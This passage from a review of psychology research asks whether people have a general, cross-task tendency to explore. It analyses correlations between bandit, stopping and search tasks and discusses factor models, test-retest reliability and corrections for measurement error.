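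However, adaptation alone would not remove a correlation, because a shift that everyone shares leaves it unchanged. Correlations fall only when people adapt differently, and Meyers and Koehler did not measure the plans individuals used. They infer this explanation from the weak correlations it is meant to explain.

Meyers and Koehler also tested whether patience predicts exploration. Exploring means giving up something now for a possible gain later, so one might expect patient people to explore more in every task. To measure patience, they gave participants 27 hypothetical choices, such as $27 today or $50 in 21 days. Patience correlated with exploration at 0.21 in the sampling paradigm, but not reliably in observe-or-bet. For the secretary problem, the correlation was 0.04 in the pilot, 0.44 in Study 3 and 0.08 in Study 4. Meyers and Koehler take this mixed pattern as further support for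 task-specific behaviour. But the three results for the secretary problem came from much the same task, so differences between tasks cannot explain why they disagree.

In an additional analysis, Meyers and Koehler got slightly different results by counting only the observations that people made before their first bet. They did this to make the scores on the two tasks more comparable, because exploration in the secretary problem ends as soon as someone hires a candidate, whereas in observe-or-bet people can return to watching after they have started to bet, perhaps out of boredom. The correlations between these early observations and the number of rejected candidates were 0.20 in the pilot, 0.19 in Study 1 and 0.04 in Study 2. This might reflect a weak general tendency to explore, but people who rush through both tasks would produce the same pattern by hiring early and betting early.

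### Seven behavioural scores from 678 people

In a registered report, Anvari and colleagues tested for weak correlations with a much larger sample. They gave 678 people five tasks and four questionnaires. They chose similar tasks because they reasoned that a general tendency should be easiest to find there. They left out foraging, where people leave mainly because the food is running out, and the secretary problem, where only the best candidate counts.

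Two of the tasks yielded two scores each. In the alien game, for example, players switch ten features of an artwork on or off. One score is the number of new combinations a player tries, and the other is how far those combinations are from the best earlier one. The two are scored separately because a player can try many combinations that differ in a single feature or a few that differ in almost everything. The table also gives the correlation between each score and the same person's score a month later, based on 254 participants.

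| Task | Exploration score | Correlation after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with five options | Share of trials on which the player switches | 0.51 |
| Bandit with five options | Share of trials on an option other than the best so far | 0.49 |
| Alien game | Average number of features changed from the best earlier combination | 0.64 |
| Alien game | Number of new combinations tried | 0.69 |
| Optional stopping | Number of boxes opened, for a small fee each | 0.44 |
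| Sampling paradigm | Number of free draws before the choice that counts | 0.47 |
| Observe-or-bet | Number of trials spent watching | 0.54 |

Including the questionnaires, there were 11 measures, which make 55 pairs. Because testing that many pairs will produce some false positives, the team divided the usual significance level of 0.05 by 55. In a sample of 678, an observed correlation then has to exceed about 0.12 to count as positive. The team also used an equivalence test, which can show that the true correlation is smaller than their threshold of 0.2. An observed correlation has to be below about 0.08 to pass that test. Correlations between 0.08 and 0.12 show neither that the true correlation is positive nor that it is smaller than 0.2.

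Nineteen of the pairs combine behavioural scores from different tasks, and only two of these had a reliably positive correlation. Both involved the distance score in the alien game, which correlated with the two bandit scores at 0.17 and 0.23, or about 3% and 5% of the variation. For 13 other pairs, the equivalence test showed that the correlation was below 0.2. The remaining four were inconclusive, with p-values that imply correlations of about 0.1 in size. None of the behavioural scores correlated reliably with a questionnaire. Witte and colleagues likewise found minimal correlations for the same strategy across their three bandit tasks, until they simplified their models.

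### How one pair of tasks gave opposite results

The sampling paradigm and observe-or-bet seem similar. In both, people use some turns to gather information without earning anything, then choose based on what they learned. Meyers and Koehler found a correlation of −0.33 between the two tasks, but Anvari and colleagues found one of 0.44 in a pilot, and both correlations were statistically significant. In Anvari and colleagues' main study, the correlation was within about 0.06 of zero.

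Anvari and colleagues attribute the earlier results to small samples, of 56 and 38 people. If the true correlation were 0.05, estimates from repeated samples of 56 people would typically miss it by about 0.13 in either direction, and only those beyond about 0.26 or −0.26 would be significant at the usual level. Any significant result would therefore be at least five times the true size, and about 15% of them would have the wrong sign. Researchers who test many pairs in small samples and focus on the significant ones will mostly find exaggerated correlations, some of them with the wrong sign.

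Sample size is probably not the whole explanation. Sampling error alone would produce a gap this large between the two estimates only about once in 5,000 comparisons. In the sampling paradigm, a few people draw far more samples than everyone else, and in a small group one or two of them can change a correlation considerably. The observe-or-bet scores in Meyers and Koehler's study were also barely consistent between rounds, and the two teams used different numbers of trials and different payments. The estimate from 678 people is much more precise than either of the others, and it shows no sign of a meaningful link.

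### Why a general factor that fitted was rejected

A general tendency might still show up in the pattern of all 11 measures even if most pairs are only weakly related. Anvari and colleagues therefore compared four factor models, three specified in advance and one derived from the first half of the data. The table shows how well each model fitted the second half, using two standard indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) indicates how much better a model fits than one that treats all 11 measures as unrelated, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, and values below about 0.06 are usually considered good.

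| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.47 | 0.106 |
| A factor for behaviour and a factor for questionnaires | 0.81 | 0.064 |
| A general factor in addition to those two | 0.94 | 0.043 |
| Separate factors for the bandit, the alien game and the questionnaires, with the other three tasks independent | 0.99 | 0.016 |

The model with a general factor in addition to the other two fits acceptably, but Anvari and colleagues rejected the idea that this factor is a general tendency to explore, because of its loadings. Higher scores mean more exploration in all 11 measures, so every loading on such a tendency should be positive. In the first half of the data, five were negative, and only the two bandit scores had loadings above 0.3. The sampling paradigm's loading was −0.24, which would mean that people with a stronger general tendency to explore take fewer samples before they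 choose.

The factor also changed from one half of the data to the other. The distance score in the alien game had a loading of −0.05 in the first half and 0.50 in the second. In both halves, the factor mainly described how people played the bandit. In the first half, its loadings were 0.46 for switching between slot machines and 0.03 for opening boxes. The factor therefore accounts for a correlation of only about 0.01 between those two scores, which is the product of their loadings.

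A model can fit well despite this because fit indices measure only how closely it reproduces the observed correlations. Most correlations between tasks were near zero, and a model can easily reproduce those with loadings near zero. An extra factor also gives the model more parameters to adjust. Fit indices don't show whether it is right to call the factor "exploration".

The task-specific model fitted better with fewer parameters. It also fitted better on average across 1,000 random splits of the data, an analysis the team had not planned in advance. They had intended to add a general factor to this model as well, but the data did not determine a unique solution.

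Even in the winning model, the factors for two of the tasks overlap. In the first half of the data, the bandit and alien-game factors had a correlation of 0.32, higher than the correlations between the individual scores because a factor leaves out some of their noise. In both tasks, players earn points on every trial and can always go back to the best option they have found, so trying another option risks a known reward. In the sampling paradigm and observe-or-bet, by contrast, players gather information and earn points separately. The overlap may therefore reflect a tendency that extends across tasks in which exploring puts a known reward at risk.

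### Stable differences that stay within a task

The retest makes it hard to dismiss these weak correlations between tasks as noise. People's first and second scores on the same behavioural measure correlated at between 0.44 and 0.69, with an average of 0.54. The lowest of these correlations is almost twice the highest correlation between different tasks, although people did the different tasks in the same session and the retest a month later.

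Chance limits how high such correlations can go. Before the main study, the team simulated players who used exactly the same strategy each time. Their scores correlated at about 0.95 between runs in the bandit task but only 0.63 in optional stopping, where someone who happens to open a good box early has less reason to continue. Real people's correlation of 0.44 in optional stopping is therefore closer to the limit than it looks, while in the bandit task more of the shortfall could be due to people changing.

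People may also behave consistently when they repeat a task for reasons other than a stable tendency to explore. Some may remember how they played the first time, and others may have trouble with the same instructions both times. The differences between people would still be specific to the task, but they would have little to do with how much people like to explore it.

Anvari and colleagues say the simplest interpretation of their results is that there is no general tendency to explore. One person might date many people before settling down and another might keep trying new foods, without either being more adventurous overall. The researchers think it is too early to accept this interpretation, partly because abstract games may not arouse the fear or excitement that could make people consistent in everyday life.

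### Studies that found consistency

Two other studies found much stronger links between tasks. *Individual differences in exploration and persistence* (Dale, Sampers and colleagues, 2018) used a chain task and a grid task. In the chain task, one key always earned one point. The other had an 80% chance of moving the player one step along a hidden chain of seven boxes, and otherwise sent them back to the start with one point. A successful press in the last box earned 100 points, but nobody told the players about it. The chance of getting there from the start without being sent back, which took seven successful presses in a row, was about 21%. The exploration score was based on how often people pressed the uncertain key. In the grid task, people had 50 clicks to open boxes containing different numbers of points, and could stop at any time and use all their remaining clicks on a box they had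 already opened. The score was the number of boxes they opened.

The two scores correlated at 0.48 among 28 students and 0.64 among another 93. The interval for the larger sample runs from about 0.50 to 0.75, so this is not a chance result of the kind Anvari and colleagues warn about. But the tasks pose nearly the same problem. In each, the player knows of a reward they can collect repeatedly and has to decide how long to keep looking for a bigger one. Anvari and colleagues accept that behaviour may carry over between tasks this similar, but argue that a general tendency would also have to appear in tasks with different structures.

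Dale and colleagues also gave the students who did the chain and grid tasks two sets of puzzles, one with words and one with patterns. Some of the puzzles secretly had no solution, and the study measured how much longer people spent on these than on the others. If a single search process controlled both kinds of task, people who explore readily in the chain and grid should also give up on puzzles sooner. The time people spent on unsolvable puzzles was strongly correlated between the two sets, at 0.64 in the first sample and 0.58 in the second. But its correlations with exploration in the chain and grid tasks were all between −0.01 and 0.07 in the larger sample.

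Dale and colleagues explain this by saying that opening another box depends on people's beliefs about whether a better reward exists, while continuing with a puzzle depends on their beliefs about whether they can solve it. Consistent with this, students with better working memory spent longer on the unsolvable puzzles but did not explore more in the chain or the grid. Puzzle time therefore partly measures ability or confidence, which could hide a weak tendency to move on. A true correlation of −0.15 would also be easy to miss with 93 people.

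Koutstaal's study is a stronger challenge because she found consistency across tasks with more varied content. In each of five tasks, 128 students saw two prompts side by side and could switch between them at any time. They thought of unusual uses for a blanket or a cup, interpreted ambiguous shapes, completed words from their first two letters, listed things that are cold or heavy, and made words from sets of nine letters. Koutstaal counted how often each student switched prompts and how many answers they gave on average before switching.

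With the letter sets excluded, the number of switches correlated between every pair of tasks, at 0.25 to 0.46, and the average number of answers before a switch correlated at 0.31 to 0.59. These correlations are well above almost all of those that Anvari and colleagues found. Koutstaal describes an earlier study of five search tasks, by Mekern and two colleagues, that found a significant correlation in switching for only one of ten pairs. That study defined a switch differently in each task, such as a change of category in one and a change of slot machine in another. Koutstaal argues that a uniform definition reveals a consistent tendency.

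The students also adapted to the tasks, switching about twice as often per answer when thinking of uses or interpreting shapes as when completing words. Yet those who switched most in one task still tended to switch more in the others. This counts against the claim that adapting to a task must override a general preference, at least for this kind of switching.

However, using the same score for every task can also create some of the agreement between tasks. A student who produces ideas quickly will give more answers before each switch in every task, whatever their attitude to exploring. Dividing the number of switches by the number of answers still leaves correlations of 0.31 to 0.43, but students with many ideas tended to score lower on this measure too, so it doesn't completely separate exploration from the speed of producing ideas. The students also did all the tasks in one session with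 the same layout, so a habit of moving between two prompts could easily carry over between tasks.

Switching prompts is also a doubtful measure of exploration. Both prompts stay on the screen, and students can return immediately to the one they left, so switching does not require giving up a known reward to learn about an alternative. Most students said they often switched because they had run out of ideas, which is more like leaving an empty patch than trying an unfamiliar slot machine.

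The letter sets are the most similar of the five tasks to the word searches in the priming experiments, but they were the exception. Switching between letter sets had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.19 with switching in the other four tasks. Koutstaal had not expected this, because the same task had correlations of 0.35 to 0.72 with the three other tasks in a pilot study of 48 students. Koutstaal suggests that rearranging nine letters takes so much working memory that the task itself determines when people switch, and personal habits have less influence.

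## The case that a general tendency exists but single tasks measure it badly

Tasks would also correlate weakly if people had a general tendency to explore but each task measured it poorly. A single question in an arithmetic exam measures a pupil's ability poorly, because the pupil may slip up or may have practised that kind of sum. Scores on any two questions can therefore correlate weakly even though the whole exam ranks pupils well. On this view, a score from one exploration task mixes the general tendency with error and with habits that matter only in that task. Researchers should then be able to detect the tendency by reducing the error in each score and combining scores from several tasks.

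Witte and colleagues tried this with the horizon task, the restless bandit and the two-armed bandit. They recruited 357 people online and kept the 236 who passed checks such as understanding the instructions and playing better than chance. Six weeks later, 175 of them returned and passed the checks again. Each session lasted about 80 minutes and included three working-memory tests and five questionnaires as well as the bandit tasks. Everyone faced the same payoffs, so two people who played identically could not look different because of luck.

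### The standard scores

The table shows the retest reliability of the usual model-based scores and of the switch rate.

| Task | Value-guided exploration | Directed exploration | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon task | 0.105 | 0.300 | 0.686 |
| Restless bandit | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.562 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.473 | 0.511 | 0.621 |

The fitted parameters all fall well below the team's threshold of 0.75, and those from the horizon task poorly predict how a person will play six weeks later. Agreement between tasks was also poor. Directed exploration in the two-armed bandit correlated at 0.39 with directed exploration in the restless bandit, but the two correlations involving the horizon task were 0.17 and 0.12. The value-guided scores barely agreed across tasks, with a correlation of −0.17 between the restless and two-armed bandits.

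The switch rate was more reliable than any fitted parameter, and its correlations between tasks ranged from 0.36 to 0.49. The three working-memory tests correlated with each other about as strongly, and psychologists generally accept that such tests measure a common capacity. Correlations of around 0.4 between single tasks are therefore compatible with a general trait.

However, some of this agreement may have nothing to do with exploration. Someone who keeps forgetting which machine paid best will switch often in all three bandit tasks. The three tasks are also similar, and in Anvari and colleagues' larger study, scores from a bandit task never correlated above 0.23 with behaviour in a different kind of task.

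### Three changes to the models

Witte and colleagues traced the poor agreement of the model-based scores partly to the models and made three changes.

They first removed V/TU, the value difference divided by total uncertainty, from Gershman's two-armed bandit model, which also includes V alone. If TU hardly varies, the two terms are nearly proportional. If TU were always 5, for example, a player with weights of 0.1 on V and 0.5 on V/TU would make the same choices as one with weights of 0.2 and 0, because both respond to 0.2 × V. Both pairs of weights fit those choices equally well, so two people who play alike can get very different value-guided scores. In the real data, V and V/TU had average correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, and people with a high weight on one nearly always had a low weight on the other (r = −0.88). Without V/TU, the weight on V captures the whole effect of value.

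The second change was to score the horizon task from the long horizon alone, which avoids the extra error in a difference between two scores. *Supplementary information for “Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks”* reports that the weights people gave to value had retest correlations of 0.57 at the long horizon and 0.52 at the short one, but the difference between these weights had a reliability of only about 0.1.

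Dropping the subtraction lets habits such as careless key-pressing affect the score again. Carelessness is probably a fairly stable trait that affects all three bandits, so the new score could be more reliable and agree better with the other tasks without measuring exploration any better.

Finally, the team combined measures from the tasks into two latent factors, one for value-guided exploration and one for directed exploration, to filter out error, task-specific habits and trade-offs in the fitting.

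The effects on reliability were mixed. In the horizon task, reliability rose from 0.105 to 0.610 for value-guided exploration but fell from 0.300 to 0.183 for directed exploration. In the two-armed bandit, it fell slightly for both. Agreement between tasks improved for value-guided exploration and stayed about the same for directed exploration. The loadings from the first session show how much each task contributes to each factor.

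| Task | Loading on the value-guided factor | Loading on the directed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon task | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Restless bandit | 0.70 | 0.89 |

All three tasks contribute substantially to the value-guided factor. Multiplying the loadings gives correlations of 0.32 to 0.42 between the improved value-guided scores. These are higher than the correlations between the original scores, but switch rates already correlated at 0.36 to 0.49 across tasks without any model. The fit of either factor alone is not evidence for that factor, because with three tasks, its three adjustable loadings reproduce the three correlations exactly.

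Using data from the second session, Witte and colleagues tested whether all six scores could depend on a single exploration factor. That model fitted badly (CFI 0.87, RMSEA 0.19), while a model with two factors fitted well (CFI 0.99, RMSEA 0.045). So even among three bandit tasks, no single factor accounts for both kinds of score, although the two factors correlated at 0.64.

### How stable the value-guided factor is

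The value-guided factor had a correlation of 0.78 between the two sessions, which were six weeks apart. This is the best evidence in the study for a lasting tendency that single tasks measure badly, since the separate value-guided scores had reliabilities of only 0.41 to 0.61. But the figures are not directly comparable, because the factor correlation estimates consistency without measurement error, while the reliabilities of single scores include that error. The working memory factor had a correlation of 0.91 over the same period.

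The loadings also allow a rough estimate of how much of each task's consistency comes from the shared factor. If the loadings were the same in both sessions, the factor alone would produce a retest correlation of 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.78, or about 0.28, in the horizon task. The observed reliability was 0.61, so more than half of the lasting differences between people in that task would be specific to it. In the restless bandit, the factor would account for about 0.38 of the observed 0.47. Poor measurement and task-specific habits can therefore both play a part, in proportions that vary by task.

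### A directed factor that depends on one task

The evidence for a general tendency towards directed exploration is weaker. Based on the squared loadings, the factor accounts for 79% of the variation in scores on the restless bandit, 20% on the two-armed bandit and 2% on the horizon task. The factor is therefore nearly the same as the restless bandit score, and the evidence that it is general depends on one correlation of about 0.4 between two tasks that both include drifting payoffs.

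The horizon task may have contributed so little because exploring in it was pointless. Witte and colleagues simulated players who always tried the less familiar machine on the first free choice of a long game. In their own version of the task, this never changed which machine looked better, because the four forced choices had already made that clear. With the noisier payoffs that Zajkowski and colleagues used, it changed which machine looked better in 12.5% of games. In the restless bandit, by contrast, simulated players earned much more if they sought out uncertain machines, and in the two-armed bandit slightly more. This supports the view that single tasks can measure exploration badly, since people had no reason to explore in the task designed to isolate directed exploration. But it also leaves only two tasks on which to base a general factor.

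People on average avoided uncertain machines in the restless bandit, so many of those who scored relatively high on the factor may only have avoided those machines less than others did.

The model with both factors gave a usable result only for the second session. For the first, it estimated a negative variance, which is impossible. Witte and colleagues suggest that directed exploration may emerge only once people have had enough practice to settle on a strategy. If so, that would be odd for a general tendency, which people should also show when a situation is new. The failure may also be purely statistical, since models often fail in this way when a factor depends mostly on one score. Either way, there is no estimate of how stable the directed factor is over time.

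### Whether the value-guided factor measures exploration

The value-guided factor is stable and draws on all three tasks, but it measures how steadily people choose. Their attitude to exploration is only one possible reason they differ in this.

The simulations give some reason to think that the factor reflects ability. In all three bandits, simulated players who put more weight on value earned more, until the advantage levelled off, and the typical participant put slightly less weight on value than the best level. Across most of the range, a higher score therefore means better play. The horizon task may have increased the influence of ability because the team's version, unlike the original, did not display earlier payoffs, so people had to remember them. Witte and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a second task that occupied people's working memory lowered their value-guided exploration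 in the horizon task.

Working memory had a correlation of 0.37 with the value-guided factor and 0.16 with the directed factor. According to the paper's abstract, the exploration factors are highly correlated with working memory and may not add anything to measures of performance. That wording is too strong, because working memory accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the value-guided factor and less than 3% in the directed one, even after allowing for measurement error. Something else must explain most of the difference in how steady people are in bandit tasks. It could be an attitude to exploration, but attention and effort are equally plausible, and the study did not measure either separately.

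If the factors capture a general tendency, people with high directed scores should describe themselves as fond of new experiences, and those with high value-guided scores perhaps as less fond of them. Participants rated themselves on the four-item exploration scale of the Curiosity and Exploration Inventory and on a six-item scale for openness, the personality trait associated with curiosity and imagination. The directed factor correlated at 0.15 with the exploration scale and −0.01 with openness, while the value-guided factor correlated at 0.05 and −0.13. None of these correlations differed reliably from zero, and neither factor was reliably related to mood or to symptoms of anxiety and depression. Unreliable questionnaires are unlikely to explain the weak correlations with the two scales, which had retest reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.88.

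Witte and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Tasks may measure how much people can explore when they are trying to do well, while questionnaires measure what they usually do. Alternatively, exploration may differ from one area of life to another, and the factors would then describe a tendency limited to situations like bandit tasks. They also suggest that their results may apply to choosing a restaurant but not to searching for a job, where the problem is when to stop looking. This would reconcile their findings with those of Anvari and colleagues, but the tendency would be much less general.

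### One dimension across nine tasks

Jach, Cools and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*, looked for variation shared across a larger set of tasks. Their 820 participants completed nine cognitive tasks, which tested several aspects of demand for information, and 15 personality measures. The variation that the tasks shared formed one dimension, which ran from people whose exploration was mostly directed, driven by uncertainty, to people whose exploration was mostly random.

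Nine tasks provide broader evidence than three that people are consistent in some way. But the dimension describes how people explore more than how much they explore. Two people at opposite ends might try unfamiliar options equally often, one to learn and the other through erratic choices. Someone's position on the dimension therefore doesn't show whether they are generally willing to give up reward for information. A dimension can also capture most of what tasks have in common and still account for only a small part of how people behave in any one of them.

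Personality did predict where people fell on the dimension. Need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking), thrill seeking and the ability to tolerate the stress of unfamiliar situations were better predictors than openness, pleasure in learning new things and discomfort at not knowing an answer, which are central to most accounts of curiosity. Extraversion and behavioural inhibition, a sensitivity to possible threats, also predicted it. These results may help explain why Witte and colleagues did not find the expected correlations between their factors and questionnaires. One of the two scales they used was openness, which was among the weaker predictors here, and they left out most of the better ones. Yet if the dimension were a general appetite for new information, openness and pleasure in learning should have been among its best predictors.

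### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Witte and colleagues say their results partly conflict with those of an earlier study by Jach and colleagues. In the earlier study, the two strategies were opposite ends of one dimension, but in theirs the two factors were positively correlated (0.64). They suggest that the results may differ because of the models, or because they removed variation specific to each task.

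Much of the apparent conflict comes from the label "value-guided exploration". A higher weight on value means less random choice, so in Witte and colleagues' data, people who chose less randomly also had higher directed scores. This matches a dimension that runs from directed to random exploration, provided that Jach and colleagues' random exploration also means variability in choice. The results still differ on how closely the strategies are linked. A correlation of 0.64 means that the factors share about 41% of their variation, and Witte and colleagues' data clearly favoured two factors over one.

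The positive correlation in the restless bandit task suggests that steadier players really were more willing to try uncertain machines, or at least less inclined to avoid them. The formula that turns beliefs into choices could in principle produce a positive correlation by itself, because noisier choices shrink the weights on both value and uncertainty towards zero. If people generally liked uncertainty, steadier players would therefore score higher on both. But people on average disliked uncertainty in this task, so their weights on it were mostly negative, and the formula alone should have given steadier players lower directed scores.

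The link does not appear everywhere. In *Individual curiosity modulates exploration in sequential book selection* (2026), people who chose books more randomly tended to have a larger information bonus (correlation 0.19). This result may again depend on how the model is written. If the noise divides the bonus, as in the original model of the horizon task, a noisier person gets a larger bonus for the same response to uncertainty. Random and directed exploration can therefore appear positively correlated in one study and negatively correlated in another, even if the people are much the same.

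### The main difference between people in one task

The largest of these samples comes from a single task. In *Individual differences in sequential decision-making* (2025), Abbaszadeh, Ozanick and colleagues analysed data from 1,001 people who each made 300 choices in a restless bandit, a task in which each of three options had a chance of giving a reward that drifted over time. They wanted to find how people differ most, without deciding beforehand which parameter to measure.

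The researchers first recorded whether each player switched options and whether they received a reward on each trial. Across two consecutive trials, these two yes-or-no facts give 16 possible histories, such as staying and winning twice in a row. The frequencies of these histories formed each player's profile. The researchers then removed differences due to how generous the payoffs happened to be and looked for the main pattern in what was left. The players fell roughly along a curve, so the researchers could rank them from one end to the other.

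Abbaszadeh and colleagues interpreted the ranks using a model that divides a person's trials into periods of exploiting one option and periods of exploring the options. The share of trials spent exploring correlated with rank at 0.88 and accounted for 77% of the variation in rank. The tendency to stay with an option after a reward came second, at 56%, while how fast people learned from rewards accounted for less than 6%. Need for cognition, one of the better predictors in Jach and colleagues' study, correlated with rank at only 0.10.

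The ranking's strong link with exploration comes partly from the method, because the ranks depend on how often people switched and the model identifies exploration mostly from the same switches. The ranking also can't separate curious players from careless ones. People near the exploratory end made choices with few repeating patterns, as someone clicking at random would, and the team notes that those who explored constantly effectively ignored the rewards.

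Even a perfect measure of exploration in this task would not show whether people have a general tendency to explore. People must differ more in some respects than in others, so any sufficiently varied set of choices will have a main axis of variation. That axis ranks people within the task, and only a second task can show whether the ranking holds elsewhere. In von Helversen and colleagues' study, people's ranking was almost the same in both versions of the bandit task but did not hold in the other tasks.

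## How much of the weak correlation is measurement error

If error hides a general tendency to explore, researchers should be able to estimate how strongly the tasks would correlate without it. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for this in 1904. It treats each score as a person's true value plus random error, and reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true values. The errors in two tasks are unrelated, so they add nothing to what the scores have in common, but they make both scores vary more. This shrinks the correlation:

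observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

If both tasks have a reliability of 0.5, for example, their scores correlate at only 0.5 even when the true values match perfectly.

### Correcting the published correlations

The table applies the correction to the standard scores from the three bandit tasks that Witte and colleagues used.

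| Scores | Observed correlation | Reliabilities | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed exploration, two-armed and restless bandits | 0.39 | 0.511 and 0.513 | 0.76 |
| Directed exploration, horizon task and the other two bandits | 0.12 and 0.17 | 0.300 and about 0.51 | 0.31 and 0.43 |
| Value-guided exploration, two-armed and restless bandits | −0.17 | 0.473 and 0.471 | −0.36 |

Measurement error may therefore hide much of the agreement between the two-armed and restless bandits. If the true correlation is 0.76, people's directed exploration in one task would account for 58% of the variation in the other. The horizon task still correlates only modestly with the other two. The value-guided scores disagree even more after the correction, because dividing by a number below 1 moves both positive and negative correlations away from zero. The formula corrects only for random error,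 so it doesn't remove the distortion that a redundant term in the two-armed bandit model caused in those scores.

Switch rates, which correlated at 0.36 to 0.49 between the bandits, rise to somewhere between 0.55 and 0.83.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. In a sample of 236 people, an observed correlation of 0.39 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.49, which becomes 0.54 to 0.96 after correction. The interval for the corrected value of 0.31 is about −0.02 to 0.62. Both corrected intervals would be wider if they allowed for uncertainty in the reliability estimates.

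The corrected correlation also depends on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. Anvari and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 and 0.23 between alien-game and bandit scores. Using the one-month retest correlations as reliabilities raises these to about 0.30 and 0.41. The team also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the parts of a test, here the blocks of a task, agree with each other. Alpha was between 0.86 and 0.90 for these scores, and using it raises the correlations only to about 0.19 and 0.26.

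Alpha includes in the true value anything that stays constant during a session, such as tiredness that day or a strategy the person happened to find. The retest correlation treats these as error, so it is better for measuring a lasting tendency. However, participants did both tasks on the same day. If tiredness makes someone play both more erratically, it strengthens the correlation between the tasks, whereas the retest correction assumes it weakens it, so the corrected value is too high. The figures of 0.30 and 0.41 are therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

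Correcting for either kind of reliability makes little difference to correlations near zero. The correlation between the sampling paradigm and observe-or-bet was within about 0.06 of zero, and correcting for their retest reliabilities of 0.47 and 0.54 raises its size to 0.12 at most. If a single tendency fully determined the true scores on both tasks, the measured scores would have correlated at about 0.50 despite the error.

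Correcting for measurement error slightly weakens one of Anvari and colleagues' conclusions. Their equivalence test showed that 13 of the 19 correlations between different tasks were below 0.2. But at the average retest reliability of 0.54, an observed correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a true one of about 0.37, so the test rules out strong links more firmly than moderate ones. The estimates themselves were all below about 0.08, and the correction raises them to at most about 0.15.

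### Why difference scores are unreliable

The horizon task has the lowest reliabilities partly because its standard scores are differences between two conditions. Suppose the conditions have reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ and a correlation of r, and scores in each have a variance of 1. The difference then has a variance of 2 − 2r, because whatever the conditions share cancels out. Everything they share is true variation, so the true part of the difference is only ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 2r. The errors are unrelated and don't cancel. This leads to the formula in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*:

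reliability of the difference = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 2r) / (2 − 2r)

If both conditions have a reliability of 0.6 and they correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the difference is (1.2 − 1) / (2 − 1), or 0.2. With each condition's variance set to 1, the difference also has a variance of 1. Each condition contributes 0.4 of error to that variance, which leaves only 0.2 for true variation.

The horizon task shows the same pattern. In Witte and colleagues' data, the weight on value had a reliability of 0.610 when measured at the long horizon alone and 0.105 when measured as the difference between horizons. The formula can account for this drop, because if both conditions had a reliability of 0.61 and correlated at 0.56, their difference would have a reliability of about 0.11.

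Subtraction lowers reliability less when both conditions are very reliable and only moderately correlated. With reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a reliability of 0.8.

A difference can also be unreliable even when the measurement is sound. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that if everyone changes by the same amount, even a perfect measure has a reliability that is close to zero or undefined, because there are no differences between people to detect. If a long horizon raised everyone's information bonus by exactly nine points, the horizon task would convincingly demonstrate directed exploration but could not rank people by it.

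### The reliability paradox

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) showed in *The reliability paradox* that many of psychology's best-known tasks have this problem. Experimenters want effects that nearly everyone shows to a similar degree, because variation between people makes an average effect harder to detect, but researchers who study individual differences need that variation. Tasks that became popular because their effects are dependable may therefore be poor measures of how people differ.

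Hedge and colleagues gave students seven such tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one, the students saw large letters made up of small ones, and on average they identified the large letters faster than the small ones. This effect was highly robust, but the size of each student's effect had a retest reliability of zero in a sample of 40.

In the flanker task, people respond to the direction of an arrow and ignore the symbols around it. The score is how much longer they take when the surrounding arrows point the other way than when they match. In the first of the team's studies, reaction times had a reliability of 0.66 with conflicting arrows and 0.74 with matching ones, but the reliability of the difference between them was only 0.40. The typical error in a person's score was just 15 milliseconds. With an error of that size, reliability would be 0.8 if the standard deviation of people's true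 scores were 30 milliseconds, but only about 0.3 if it were 10.

The team also applied Spearman's correction to four tasks that supposedly measure self-control. The correlation between two tests of holding back a response rose from 0.52 to 0.90, but the correlation between slowing in the flanker task and slowing in a similar test of distraction rose only from 0.14 to 0.25. Other correlations were negative, and the correction made them more negative. It therefore shows a close link between two of the tasks, but no single trait behind all four.

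The paradox fits directed exploration in the horizon task. In Witte and colleagues' data, people on average had a clearly stronger preference for the less familiar machine at the long horizon in both sessions, but individual scores had a reliability of 0.300. The paradox doesn't fit the value-guided score from the same task, because the average difference between horizons in that score disappeared in the second session.

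It is also a poor explanation for the results of Anvari and colleagues, who mostly used simple counts on which people differed widely. In the sampling paradigm, for instance, people's averages ranged from 2 to 100 draws per round, with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 20.

### Retests of fitted parameters

Low reliability can mean that a task measures people badly or that people change. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two. They retested 69 people on a two-armed bandit after five weeks and estimated each person's weight on value and two learning rates, which describe how much people adjust their expectations after gains and after losses.

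When the team fitted their simpler model to each person separately, none of the three retest correlations was above 0.16. They then used hierarchical fitting, which also estimates how parameters vary across the group and uses this to steady each person's estimates. The correlation for the weight on value rose to 0.41, but those for the learning rates were only about 0.2.

The researchers also simulated people whose parameters never changed. With hierarchical fitting, the retest correlations for these simulated people were between 0.63 and 0.86, so the task could have measured stable people fairly well. The real participants had probably changed how they learned, unless the model described them poorly.

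Reliabilities vary widely between studies. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports 0.60 to 0.63 for learning rates in a four-armed bandit, and about 0.5 for sensitivity to reward and punishment. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* reports 0.23 to 0.53 for a game that people played many times.

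*Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* measured directed exploration itself in two sessions and found a correlation of 0.59 between them. The weight on value had a correlation of about zero, which is hard to reconcile with the stable value-guided factor that Witte and colleagues found. The paper attributes the change to tyrosine, a substance the body uses to make dopamine, which participants took in one of the two sessions. This explanation works only if tyrosine affected people differently, because an equal shift in everyone would not have lowered the correlation.

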